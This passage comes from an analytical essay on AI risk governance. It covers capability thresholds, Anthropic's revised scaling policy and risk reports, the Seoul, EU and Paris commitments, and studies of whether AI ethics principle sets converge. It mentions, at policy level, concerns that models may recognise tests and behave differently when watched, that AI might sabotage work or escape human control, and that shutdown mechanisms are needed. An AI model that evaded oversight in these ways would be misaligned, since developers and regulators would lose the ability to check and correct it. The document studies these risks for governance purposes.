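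1. **Name a dangerous ability.** The developer decides that it is worried about a model helping amateurs to make a known biological weapon.
2. **Fix a capability threshold.** It specifies how much help would be too much. Anthropic's threshold is significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree.
3. **Test at set intervals.** The developer might ask students to plan harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, some with the model and some without, and repeat the test as the model improves.
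4. **Tie safeguards to the result.** If the students with the model do much better, the developer has to filter dangerous answers, restrict who can use the model and protect its weights from theft.
5. **Stop if the safeguards fall short.** If testers can still get dangerous help from the model, the developer holds it back, and may have to stop training a more capable one.

The developer should choose the threshold before it sees the results, for the same reason that a company using IEEE 7010 should choose its indicators before release. The developer also needs a safety margin, since a model may cross the threshold between tests.

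Capability thresholds are an imperfect substitute for measuring risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold specifies neither, so a model just above the threshold with excellent safeguards could be less dangerous than a model just below it with none. The paper warns more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier models, the most capable ones, may conflict with established risk management or even undermine it.

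### Asilomar, Seoul and the European code

The procedure developed gradually. The 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 contain the aim but almost none of the steps. Their supporters agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and called for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves and for planning for catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". The planning advice is sensible only if somebody can estimate the expected impact, which in the example above could be anything from 1 to 10,000.

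The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were much closer to a procedure than the Asilomar principles. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, to explain how they would stay below them, and to publish their frameworks. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. The Asilomar principles contained no such promise to stop. But each company would define its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

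The European Union added more detail in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, and deals with four risks in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- offensive cyber capabilities
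- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It decides which tiers are acceptable, leaves a safety margin, and runs lighter tests between full evaluations, for example after a set amount of time or computing power. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The developer still makes the central judgment, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it must now send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

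### Company frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation in the EU, California and New York.

Anthropic's first version followed all five steps. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, it would pause development and deployment. On 24 February 2026, it dropped that commitment. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The version that took effect on 8 July was still the current one on Anthropic's policy page in early December. It has four thresholds:

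| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones, including filters, controls on access and protection of the weights | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
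| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more uses, and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
| AI systems have enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Argue convincingly that the systems will not do this |
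| AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log and monitor all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, test the models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make the case for hostile states, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

The last column is a strong form of precaution because the developer has to make the case for safety before continuing. The middle column is weaker because Anthropic commits to particular safeguards and reports, but says of the more ambitious recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

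Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Total risk could then go up. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal of danger, and they think removing the promise to pause makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They became more positive partly because the old promise had always contained an escape clause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more tightly than it had.

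It is probably better for a company to be honest about what it will do. But the change removed the fifth step, which distinguishes preventive safety from careful risk management. Anthropic no longer promises to stop at a particular point, though it could still decide to, and says it would if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The risk reports replace the promise with a case built from specific claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims, for example, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) is low. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in a test poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. An outsider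 can examine each claim, which isn't possible with a bare statement that a model is safe.

### How Anthropic crossed a threshold

The automated-research threshold became important in November 2026, and it shows how difficult it is to apply even a carefully written one.

A company meets it in one of two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI makes overall progress twice as fast. Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as two years' worth of progress in one year. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is

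3 × 3 = 9

Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the company would need to achieve that in a single year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than, for example, hiring more people.

In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate.

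Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

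Acting on a forecast is a strength from a precautionary point of view, because a company that waited for the doubling to appear in its data would start its extra safeguards after the research they were meant to govern. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted some of its forecasts from the material METR could discuss publicly.

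### The training delay

Anthropic did slow down later that month. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the key paragraph of his essay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

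The preventive-safety position calls for acting without waiting for an incident. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Others are less sure how much the delay achieves. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that his group, the AI Futures Project, used a model to estimate the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities and got a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

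Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next one. He estimates that if developers kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they don't measure how much safer Anthropic's next model will be if the security work succeeds.

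### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made a more general commitment on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies that signed that day, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration remained open for signature, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a slightly different list, dated the next day, that includes the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone.

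Signatories aim to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also want a system for sharing alerts about serious incidents and "precursor signals" of serious harm, so they would not have to wait for the harm itself. Developers made two more specific promises:

- They will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk.
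- They will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The second promise is important because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. But signatories did not agree on when to use the shutdown mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. The Paris Call is weaker on stopping than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to name a point at which it would not go ahead.

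### Resilience when probabilities are unknown

All these measures are meant to control what AI models can do or who can use them. A different response to unknown probabilities is to make society better able to withstand whatever happens.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) make this argument in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI website on 4 December. The article gives their own views, not the OECD's, and introduces a short guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They distinguish risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe an event is, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, we may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become.

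Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": they can act on limited information or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late. Waiting is also a decision, because people are already using AI. The share of firms in OECD countries that use it rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025. The guide recommends spending less effort on predicting the exact danger and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt.

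In the example of the risky release, suppose that better hospitals, stockpiles and monitoring for new diseases would cut the loss from 1,000,000 to 100,000. The break-even probability then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the worst expected result improves from −9,900 to −900. Nobody has to know the true probability to see that these measures help, but deciding how much to spend on them would require some idea of it.

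Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe where such measures can take effect. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails in order to steal a company's secrets:

1. **Avoid the harmful use.** The company makes its employees' contact details harder to find.
2. **Defend against it.** It trains staff to recognise fake emails and lets very few of them see the most sensitive files.
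3. **Remedy the damage.** It plants misleading documents among the real ones, so that a thief gets less from the theft.

They argue that limits on models will work less well over time because advanced models keep getting cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that applies to a handful of large companies now might eventually have to cover thousands of small developers, some of whom will ignore it. Limits can also block good uses. For example, removing information about viruses from a model so that it can't help terrorists also makes it of little use to medical students.

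Bernardi and colleagues see resilience as a complement to limits on models, and that seems right. A town can prepare for floods, but preparation helps much less against a disease that spreads before anyone notices it.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty, arguing that regulators can't prevent outcomes nobody can foresee, so they should accept some harm as inevitable and concentrate on redress and insurance. This is reasonable advice for the many ordinary harms that money can repair. It is much weaker for catastrophes, since an insurer might not survive to pay the claims. It also assumes that the harms are unforeseeable, but developers have already named several of the worst ones.

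### Does precaution also forbid delay?

Caution can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, every month of delay means some patients miss a treatment. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that strong precaution is paralysing. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against risking serious harm forbids them all.

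This objection is decisive against a strong form that demands proof of complete safety. It is weaker against a temporary delay that developers use to learn something. Suppose that a delay loses 5 units of the benefit, and that tests during the delay would reliably show whether the chance of disaster is 1 in a million or 1 in 100. The developer then releases the model only in the first case. Testing is better than immediate release if the chance that the pessimists are right is above about 0.05 percent, and better than giving up on the model if that chance is below about 95 percent. Developers can therefore have a good reason to wait even when they are very unsure who is right.

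By this calculation, a delay is worthwhile only if the tests are reliable and the developer uses the time. Otherwise, it harms the patients and benefits nobody. The result also depends on the enormous size of the possible loss, so it would not justify a similar delay for a translation program.

The precautionary case for a pause leaves out competitors, who might use the time to catch up. People who take the danger seriously disagree sharply about whether to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and prefers to slow down. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Both apply precaution, but they differ over how long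 it will take to make very capable AI safe and what China would do. The precautionary principle can't settle either question.

### Developers who judge their own models

Even people who accept capability thresholds may not want AI companies to set them. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should "be permitted to police and regulate itself", and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow the race down. Williams and Freund similarly object that the framework leaves Anthropic in effect "grading its own homework", because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

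Tying strict duties to a threshold also gives a company a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed the threshold, and that reason gets stronger the more the company would have to give up. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy. Under a softer commitment, a company gives up less by honestly announcing that it has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic did announce in November that it had met its research threshold. But the announcement had fewer consequences than it would have had under a policy that required a pause.

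Companies can reply that they had to write the first frameworks without a regulator's thresholds because none existed. Anthropic agrees that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies and let the government block dangerous training or releases. METR's review suggests that outside scrutiny can help, since it found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much research had sped up.

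The reply is a good defence of company frameworks as a first step, but it concedes most of the objection. Outside reviewers would also face the problem that experts don't yet know how to measure these risks well. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects contested judgment calls. He prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance without deciding whether a model is safe, though someone would still have to set the limit.

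## Whether the principle sets share a common core

The four positions set different standards for harm, but researchers who compare principle sets often conclude that the sets largely agree. If so, a developer's choice of set matters little, and an inspector could check a company against any of them and reach a similar verdict.

Two reviews made the claim of a common core well known. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a "global convergence" on five principles. A year later, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 prominent documents. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, quote their conclusion that "the conversation around principled AI is beginning to converge". Both teams also found that different documents can describe the same principle quite differently.

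The organisations that issue these principle sets have little in common. The documents that Jobin's team collected came from, among others, a Spanish telephone company, Norway's data protection authority and a Japanese society of AI researchers. If such different organisations arrived at the same list, they were probably responding to real features of AI and not just to their own interests. This inference holds only if they worked separately and mean the same things by the same words.

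### The counting studies

The first count was small. Floridi and Cowls sorted the 47 principles in six documents into five, a result that Floridi and other colleagues had first published in 2018. Jobin and colleagues then examined 84 documents, as follows:

1. They looked through online collections of AI guidelines, searched Google and followed up references until 23 April 2019. They included documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek.
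2. One researcher labelled every relevant passage. This produced 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles.
3. Two researchers grouped those labels under categories taken from the literature on ethics, and ended up with eleven.
4. They counted how many documents mentioned each category at least once.

None of the eleven principles appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. The next most common, beneficence, appeared in 41 documents, while sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

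Fjeld's team grouped 47 principles into eight themes. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, summarise the results, which show much more agreement than the larger sample:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
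| Privacy | 56% | 97% |
| Safety and security | 71%, counted together with non-maleficence | 81% |

The other three themes were professional responsibility (78 percent), human control of technology (69 percent) and the promotion of human values (69 percent).

Corrêa and colleagues tested the claim on 200 documents and searched in Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese as well as English, French and German. The five most common of their 17 categories were similar to those in the earlier reviews, and the category for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness appeared in 78 percent of documents. The main result therefore held in a sample more than twice as large. A single researcher made all the final classifications, which kept the criteria consistent, but nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

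*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025), the most recent overview, combines ten reviews published between 2018 and 2024. Fairness or justice is among the leading principles in nine of the reviews, and privacy and transparency are in eight each. The reviews cover 612 items, but many documents appear in several reviews. The reviews also aren't equally good evidence. One tracked four principles chosen in advance, so it could not have found different ones. Another examined no guidelines, only 93 research articles on auditing, and its researchers added three principles that none of the articles explicitly mentioned.

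The counts are also getting old. Almost two thirds of the documents in the sample of 200 date from 2017 to 2019. Jobin's team finished collecting a month before the OECD adopted its Recommendation, and more than two years before UNESCO adopted its own. Almost all the guidelines in these reviews predate ChatGPT, the OECD's 2024 revision, the Seoul commitments and the company frameworks with capability thresholds. The reviews therefore provide very little evidence on whether preventive safety, as companies now practise it, is part of a common core.

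### Why separate counts don't add up to a core

A common core suggests a group of principles that most documents contain together. Each of five principles appears in more than half of the documents, but this does not show that most documents contain them together.

Among the 84 documents, 11 lack transparency, 16 lack fairness, 24 lack non-maleficence, 24 lack responsibility and 37 lack privacy. That makes

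11 + 16 + 24 + 24 + 37 = 112 gaps

Since omissions outnumber the documents, every document could omit at least one of the five principles. This is unlikely, because the omissions probably cluster in short documents that mention only two or three principles, but the published totals don't rule it out. Counting the documents that contain all five would be a better test of a common core.

The same calculation supports the claim much more strongly in the Harvard sample. Converted back into document counts, the percentages show that all 36 documents include fairness, one lacks privacy, one lacks accountability, two lack transparency and seven lack safety and security. Even if these 11 gaps all fall in different documents, at least 25 of the 36 contain all five principles. This is good evidence that prominent documents share a vocabulary, but weaker evidence about principle sets in general, because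 Fjeld's team chose prominent documents, whose drafters are especially likely to have read one another's work.

### Harm, safety and precaution in one category

Non-maleficence, the third most common principle in the sample of 84 documents, is the most important one for comparing the four positions. Jobin and colleagues report it in 60 documents, but their category combines nine labels: non-maleficence, security, safety, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, and non-subversion.

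This category would include a bank's promise to protect its software from hackers, a rule that AI must never hurt anyone, and a call for precautions against a catastrophe that may never happen. The count of 60 therefore doesn't separate "do no harm" from preventive safety. In the extreme case, each document would use only one of the nine labels, and no label would need to appear in more than seven documents. The real overlap is surely much greater, but the total doesn't show how much.

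The more detailed part of the review shows that some of the 60 documents counted in this category disagree about whether AI must avoid all harm. Jobin's team cites six of them, including Google's principles and the European expert group's guidelines, for the rule that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. It cites thirteen others, including the Asilomar principles, for the view that people should assess, reduce or mitigate risks because some damage may be unavoidable. The team identifies this as a conflict between "avoiding harm at all costs" and balancing risks against benefits.

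Other reviewers drew the boundaries in different places:

| Review | Avoiding harm | Safety | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | Non-maleficence, which includes privacy | Security is part of non-maleficence | Beneficence |
| Jobin and colleagues | Non-maleficence | Part of non-maleficence | Beneficence |
| Fjeld and colleagues | No theme of its own | Safety and security | Promotion of human values |
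| Corrêa and colleagues | Beneficence and non-maleficence | Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness | Beneficence and non-maleficence |
| Papademas and colleagues | Safety, security and non-maleficence | Safety, security and non-maleficence | Humanity, beneficence and sustainability |

The Corrêa review puts doing good and avoiding harm in one category, so its totals don't distinguish IEEE's aim of human flourishing from UNESCO's demand to preclude harm. None of these reviews has a category for the OECD's standard of reasonable risk.

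The boundaries between principles also affect how much agreement there seems to be. In the overview by Papademas's team, non-maleficence is a leading principle in three of the ten reviews, and safety in four others. Once the team treats the two as the same principle, it is a leading principle in seven of the ten.

Reviewers can't avoid grouping, since nobody could make sense of 1,180 separate labels, and Jobin's team published the labels in each category so that readers can see what it combined. But how often people mention a principle is a poor guide to how much weight they would give it in a conflict. A hospital's rules may mention handwashing far more often than saving lives. Jobin's team nevertheless suggests that preventing harm takes precedence over promoting good in the AI community, because labels for the first outnumber labels for the second by a factor of 1.5. The category for avoiding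 harm also had nine labels, compared with six for doing good, so more passages could qualify for it.

### The OECD's missing privacy principle

Counting words by computer avoids some of these judgments but creates other problems. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) searched the principles in 100 selected documents and websites for 33 keywords and found 521 occurrences in 29 countries. They then compared the most widespread principles with those of three international bodies and concluded that the OECD's principles do not include privacy or responsibility.

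Tidjon and Khomh are wrong that the OECD's principles omit privacy. In 2019, the second principle required respect for human rights and democratic values, expressly including "privacy and data protection". The risk management clause also mentioned privacy. Tidjon and Khomh list only the OECD's five headings, and the second principle's heading was "Human-centred values and fairness". It seems they searched the headings and not the paragraphs beneath them. They make the same mistake about the G20, whose principles have the same 2019 wording.

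Their point about responsibility is slightly stronger, since the OECD has a principle of accountability and none of responsibility. But the whole list is titled "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and a search of the full text would have found the word.

A keyword search can also find principles that aren't there. The search pattern for safety matches any word that contains "safe", including "safeguards". South Africa's entry in the dataset is a set of recommendations by the institute Research ICT Africa, including one to "introduce safeguards to balance AI opportunities and risks". Tidjon and Khomh list safety among South Africa's principles. If the match came from that recommendation, the search counted a statement about balancing risks and benefits as a safety principle. The institute also recommends defining African values for AI and aligning frameworks with them.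 None of the 33 keywords captures that idea, though it may be the most distinctive one in the document.

### Copies and close relatives

Ten documents that share a principle provide less support for it if their drafters copied one another. The sample of 84 documents contains two versions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, three annual reports by the AI Now Institute, and two documents each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft.

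The sample also contains both the 2018 report by Floridi and his colleagues and the six documents it summarises, so a principle that appears in all six documents is counted seven times.

An unusual word can show where a document's ideas came from. Floridi and his colleagues had added "explicability" to the medical principles, and four months later it was among the principles of the European expert group, of which Floridi was a member. The group also drew on IEEE's first edition, so the sample does not contain four independent opinions in the group's guidelines, Floridi's report and IEEE's two versions.

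International texts are even more closely related. The G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of governments and experts, both use the OECD's five headings from 2019. Tidjon and Khomh compare national principles with the OECD, G20 and Global Partnership texts as if these were separate benchmarks, though all three are the same text.

Copying can inflate the measured level of agreement. Suppose that seven out of ten documents include a certain principle, but five of those seven copied it from the same original. Counting those five as one leaves six independent sources, three of which include the principle, so agreement falls from 70 percent to 50 percent. Nobody seems to have made this correction for the well-known counts, and it would be difficult because drafters often don't reveal what they copied.

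The problem also affects attempts to confirm one list with another. Papademas and colleagues find a clear alignment between the leading principles in their ten reviews and the European expert group's seven requirements. But some of those reviews had counted the group's guidelines among their documents, so part of the alignment comes from comparing the guidelines with themselves.

Agreement still matters when a government copies another body's wording, because adopting the wording means accepting it. Such agreement shows which commitments governments have made, but it is much weaker evidence that the commitments are correct or complete. It is also little evidence of how strictly a government understands them. France belongs to both UNESCO and the OECD, so it has endorsed UNESCO's call for measures to "preclude" any possible harm as well as the OECD's text, which rules out only "unreasonable"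 risks. It may see no conflict between the two, or it may not have had to choose yet.

### Whose principles the counts leave out

The word "global" should be used with particular caution. Jobin and colleagues found 20 documents from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together two fifths of their sample. They found none from Africa or South America, apart from those of international organisations. The sample also has one document from India and none from China, probably because the team didn't search in Chinese.

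Corrêa and colleagues covered China somewhat better, with 11 Chinese documents out of 200. But South America, Africa and Oceania together still account for less than 4.5 percent, and India again has only one document. The researchers warn against concluding that people in these places aren't interested in AI ethics, since they may discuss it in other languages or other kinds of documents.

Even their sample suggests regional differences. The combined category of beneficence and non-maleficence is among the five most common principles in Asian documents, appearing in 74 percent of them, compared with 34 percent of documents from the United States. Because the category is so broad, the figures don't show whether Asian drafters are more concerned with preventing harm, doing good or both.

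#### Chinese and European principles

China's best-known lists date from 2019. The Beijing AI Principles, which Morley and colleagues cited as evidence of agreement beyond the West, have fifteen entries on research, use and governance. They share much of their vocabulary with the OECD's text, including privacy, fairness, transparency and the control of risks. One entry, which has no counterpart in the OECD's text, calls for continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The Beijing list is closer to the Asilomar principles than to the OECD's on that subject.

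A national expert committee published eight principles a few weeks later: harmony and friendship, fairness and justice, tolerance and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Fung and Etienne compared them with the seven requirements of the European expert group. They found several of the same ideas in both, but with important differences in meaning:

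| Subject | European guidelines | Chinese principles |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Protects individuals and groups, for example by gender, ethnicity or disability | Also aims to upgrade all industries, reduce regional disparities and prevent data monopolies |
| Privacy | Protects people from companies and from the state | Protects people from companies and criminals, while the state keeps access |
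| Bias | AI "must" be fair | Developers should eliminate discrimination "as much as possible" |
| Transparency | Required | Developers should "continuously improve" it |

Privacy is the clearest example of why a shared word doesn't establish a shared principle. Suppose a city wants to combine residents' travel records, purchases and messages in one police database. A European official could object on grounds of privacy. On Fung and Etienne's reading, a Chinese official could endorse privacy just as sincerely and see no conflict with the database, provided that no company misused the data. A reviewer would record privacy as a principle for both officials, even though they disagree about the database.

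The contrast between strict European and flexible Chinese wording is less convincing. The European guidelines were voluntary, and some of their wording on harm is flexible too. Fung and Etienne trace the differences to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions, but they also note that Japan has a similar Confucian heritage and relatively low public trust in government. Their article is a close reading of two documents, so it can show that a difference in meaning exists but not how common such differences are.

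China has also accepted some of the international texts. It belongs to the G20, which welcomed the OECD's wording, and to UNESCO, whose Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance. On paper, China and the European Union agree more than a comparison of their own lists suggests, though they may not mean the same thing by "mass surveillance".

#### What users prefer

All these lists express the views of institutions. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia what they valued as users. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and then chose eleven times between two AI systems, each with four of the eleven principles that Jobin's team had identified. Participants had to give up some principles to get others, which institutions don't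 have to do when they write a long list.

Privacy came first overall, followed by fairness and transparency, with sustainability and solidarity last. The preferences were fairly mild. According to the researchers' model, about 56 percent of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity instead.

By the same model, the figure was about 60 percent in Australia and only 52 percent in China. Non-maleficence differed even more between the two countries. It was almost level with privacy at the top of the Australian ranking but seventh in the Chinese one, where fairness and transparency led.

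These comparisons need some care because the team recruited its Chinese participants through a different online platform from the others, and people who use such platforms aren't typical of their countries. The Chinese participants may also have answered less consistently, which would make all their preferences look weaker and could explain why most of the Chinese estimates are small. It wouldn't explain the change in order, although several of the Chinese estimates are so close together that their exact ranks are uncertain.

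The type of system mattered about as much as the country. People gave non-maleficence much more weight in medicine than in banking, where fairness came first. This is sensible, because a wrong diagnosis is much more likely to kill someone than a wrong loan decision. Given this difference, a single ranking of principles for every use of AI might not match what people want, even within one country.

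The researchers sorted participants into four groups. The largest, with 47 percent of participants, showed no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave ethics to regulators. Many of them may instead have found the choices tedious and clicked more or less at random. Either way, the study offers little support for the idea that the principle sets merely record strong priorities that the public shares.

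#### An unreliable comparison

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, compares the European Union, the United States, China and IEEE and counts how often each one's documents mention different principles, but its figures are not safe to use.

Du counted different principles for different places. The European list includes fairness and human oversight. The Chinese list has neither, but includes "technological sovereignty" and "national strategic development", which the European list lacks. Du never measured fairness for China, so the missing score doesn't mean a low one. The percentages for the United States and for China each add up to 107, although they are supposed to be shares of a total. The tables also include no measure of agreement between coders. A section on IEEE ends with "Let me know if you need adjustments to specific sections", which looks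 like leftover text from a chatbot. This is a good reason to check the numbers against the original documents before relying on them, though it doesn't prove that they were invented.

### How far the agreement goes

The evidence is enough to show that the principle sets agree at the first of the four levels, the use of the same words. Fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety recur across different samples and sorting methods. The agreement is mainly among documents from North America, Europe and East Asia, and an unknown part of it is due to copying.

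Issuers only partly agree on what the principles mean. Most would probably recognise the same clear violations, such as a lender that secretly charges one ethnic group more, but they differ on less obvious cases and on who is responsible. Corrêa and colleagues found that some documents define fairness as AI creating economic opportunities for everyone, while others define it as AI not unjustly harming people. A company could meet the second definition by withdrawing a biased product, without doing anything to meet the first. Corrêa and colleagues also found that most documents hold developers accountable for their systems, but some extend accountability to users or even to the algorithms.

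The reviews have found more variety than agreement at the third level, required action. For transparency, Jobin and colleagues list proposals to disclose source code, data, the evidence for using AI, its limitations, the people responsible, the money invested and the possible impact. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly propose audits, while companies tend to suggest technical solutions. Some proposed actions also conflict with each other. For instance, collecting more data about minorities may make a system fairer, but it can interfere with giving people more control over their data.

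There is no good evidence that the principle sets agree at the fourth level, priority. Counting how many documents mention each principle can't show such agreement, because a document that mentions both privacy and safety adds one to each total, whichever its drafters would put first. Jobin's team concluded that it was unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

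Two further studies could settle much of what is still uncertain. In the first, researchers would read current documents and separate the questions that earlier reviews combined, such as how likely a harm must be before a duty applies, whether benefits can justify it, who has to prove what, and when a developer must stop. At least two people would independently code the full text of each document in its original language. The researchers would then group documents that derive from the same source and report the results with and without the copies.

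The second study would test what people do with the documents. Researchers could recruit 40 teams of developers and randomly assign each team the UNESCO text, the OECD text, the IEEE text or a preventive-safety framework, with ten teams per document. Every team would consider the same 20 cases, including some in which two principles conflict, and decide whether to release the system, change it or stop.

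The most important comparison would be between teams using the same document. Two teams using the OECD text might agree on 16 of 20 cases on average. If a team using the OECD text and a team using the UNESCO text agree on 15, the choice between those documents makes little difference, but if they agree on only 9, it makes a large difference. If even teams using the same document agree on only 9, the principles are too vague to guide them, however similar the documents' wording.

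## Where the four positions give different answers

Without such an experiment, one can still compare the documents clause by clause. The table uses one document for each position: UNESCO's Recommendation for do no harm, the OECD's Recommendation for reasonable risk, and the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* for well-being by design. For preventive safety, it uses the promises sixteen companies made in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

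| Question | Do no harm | Reasonable risk | Well-being by design | Preventive safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
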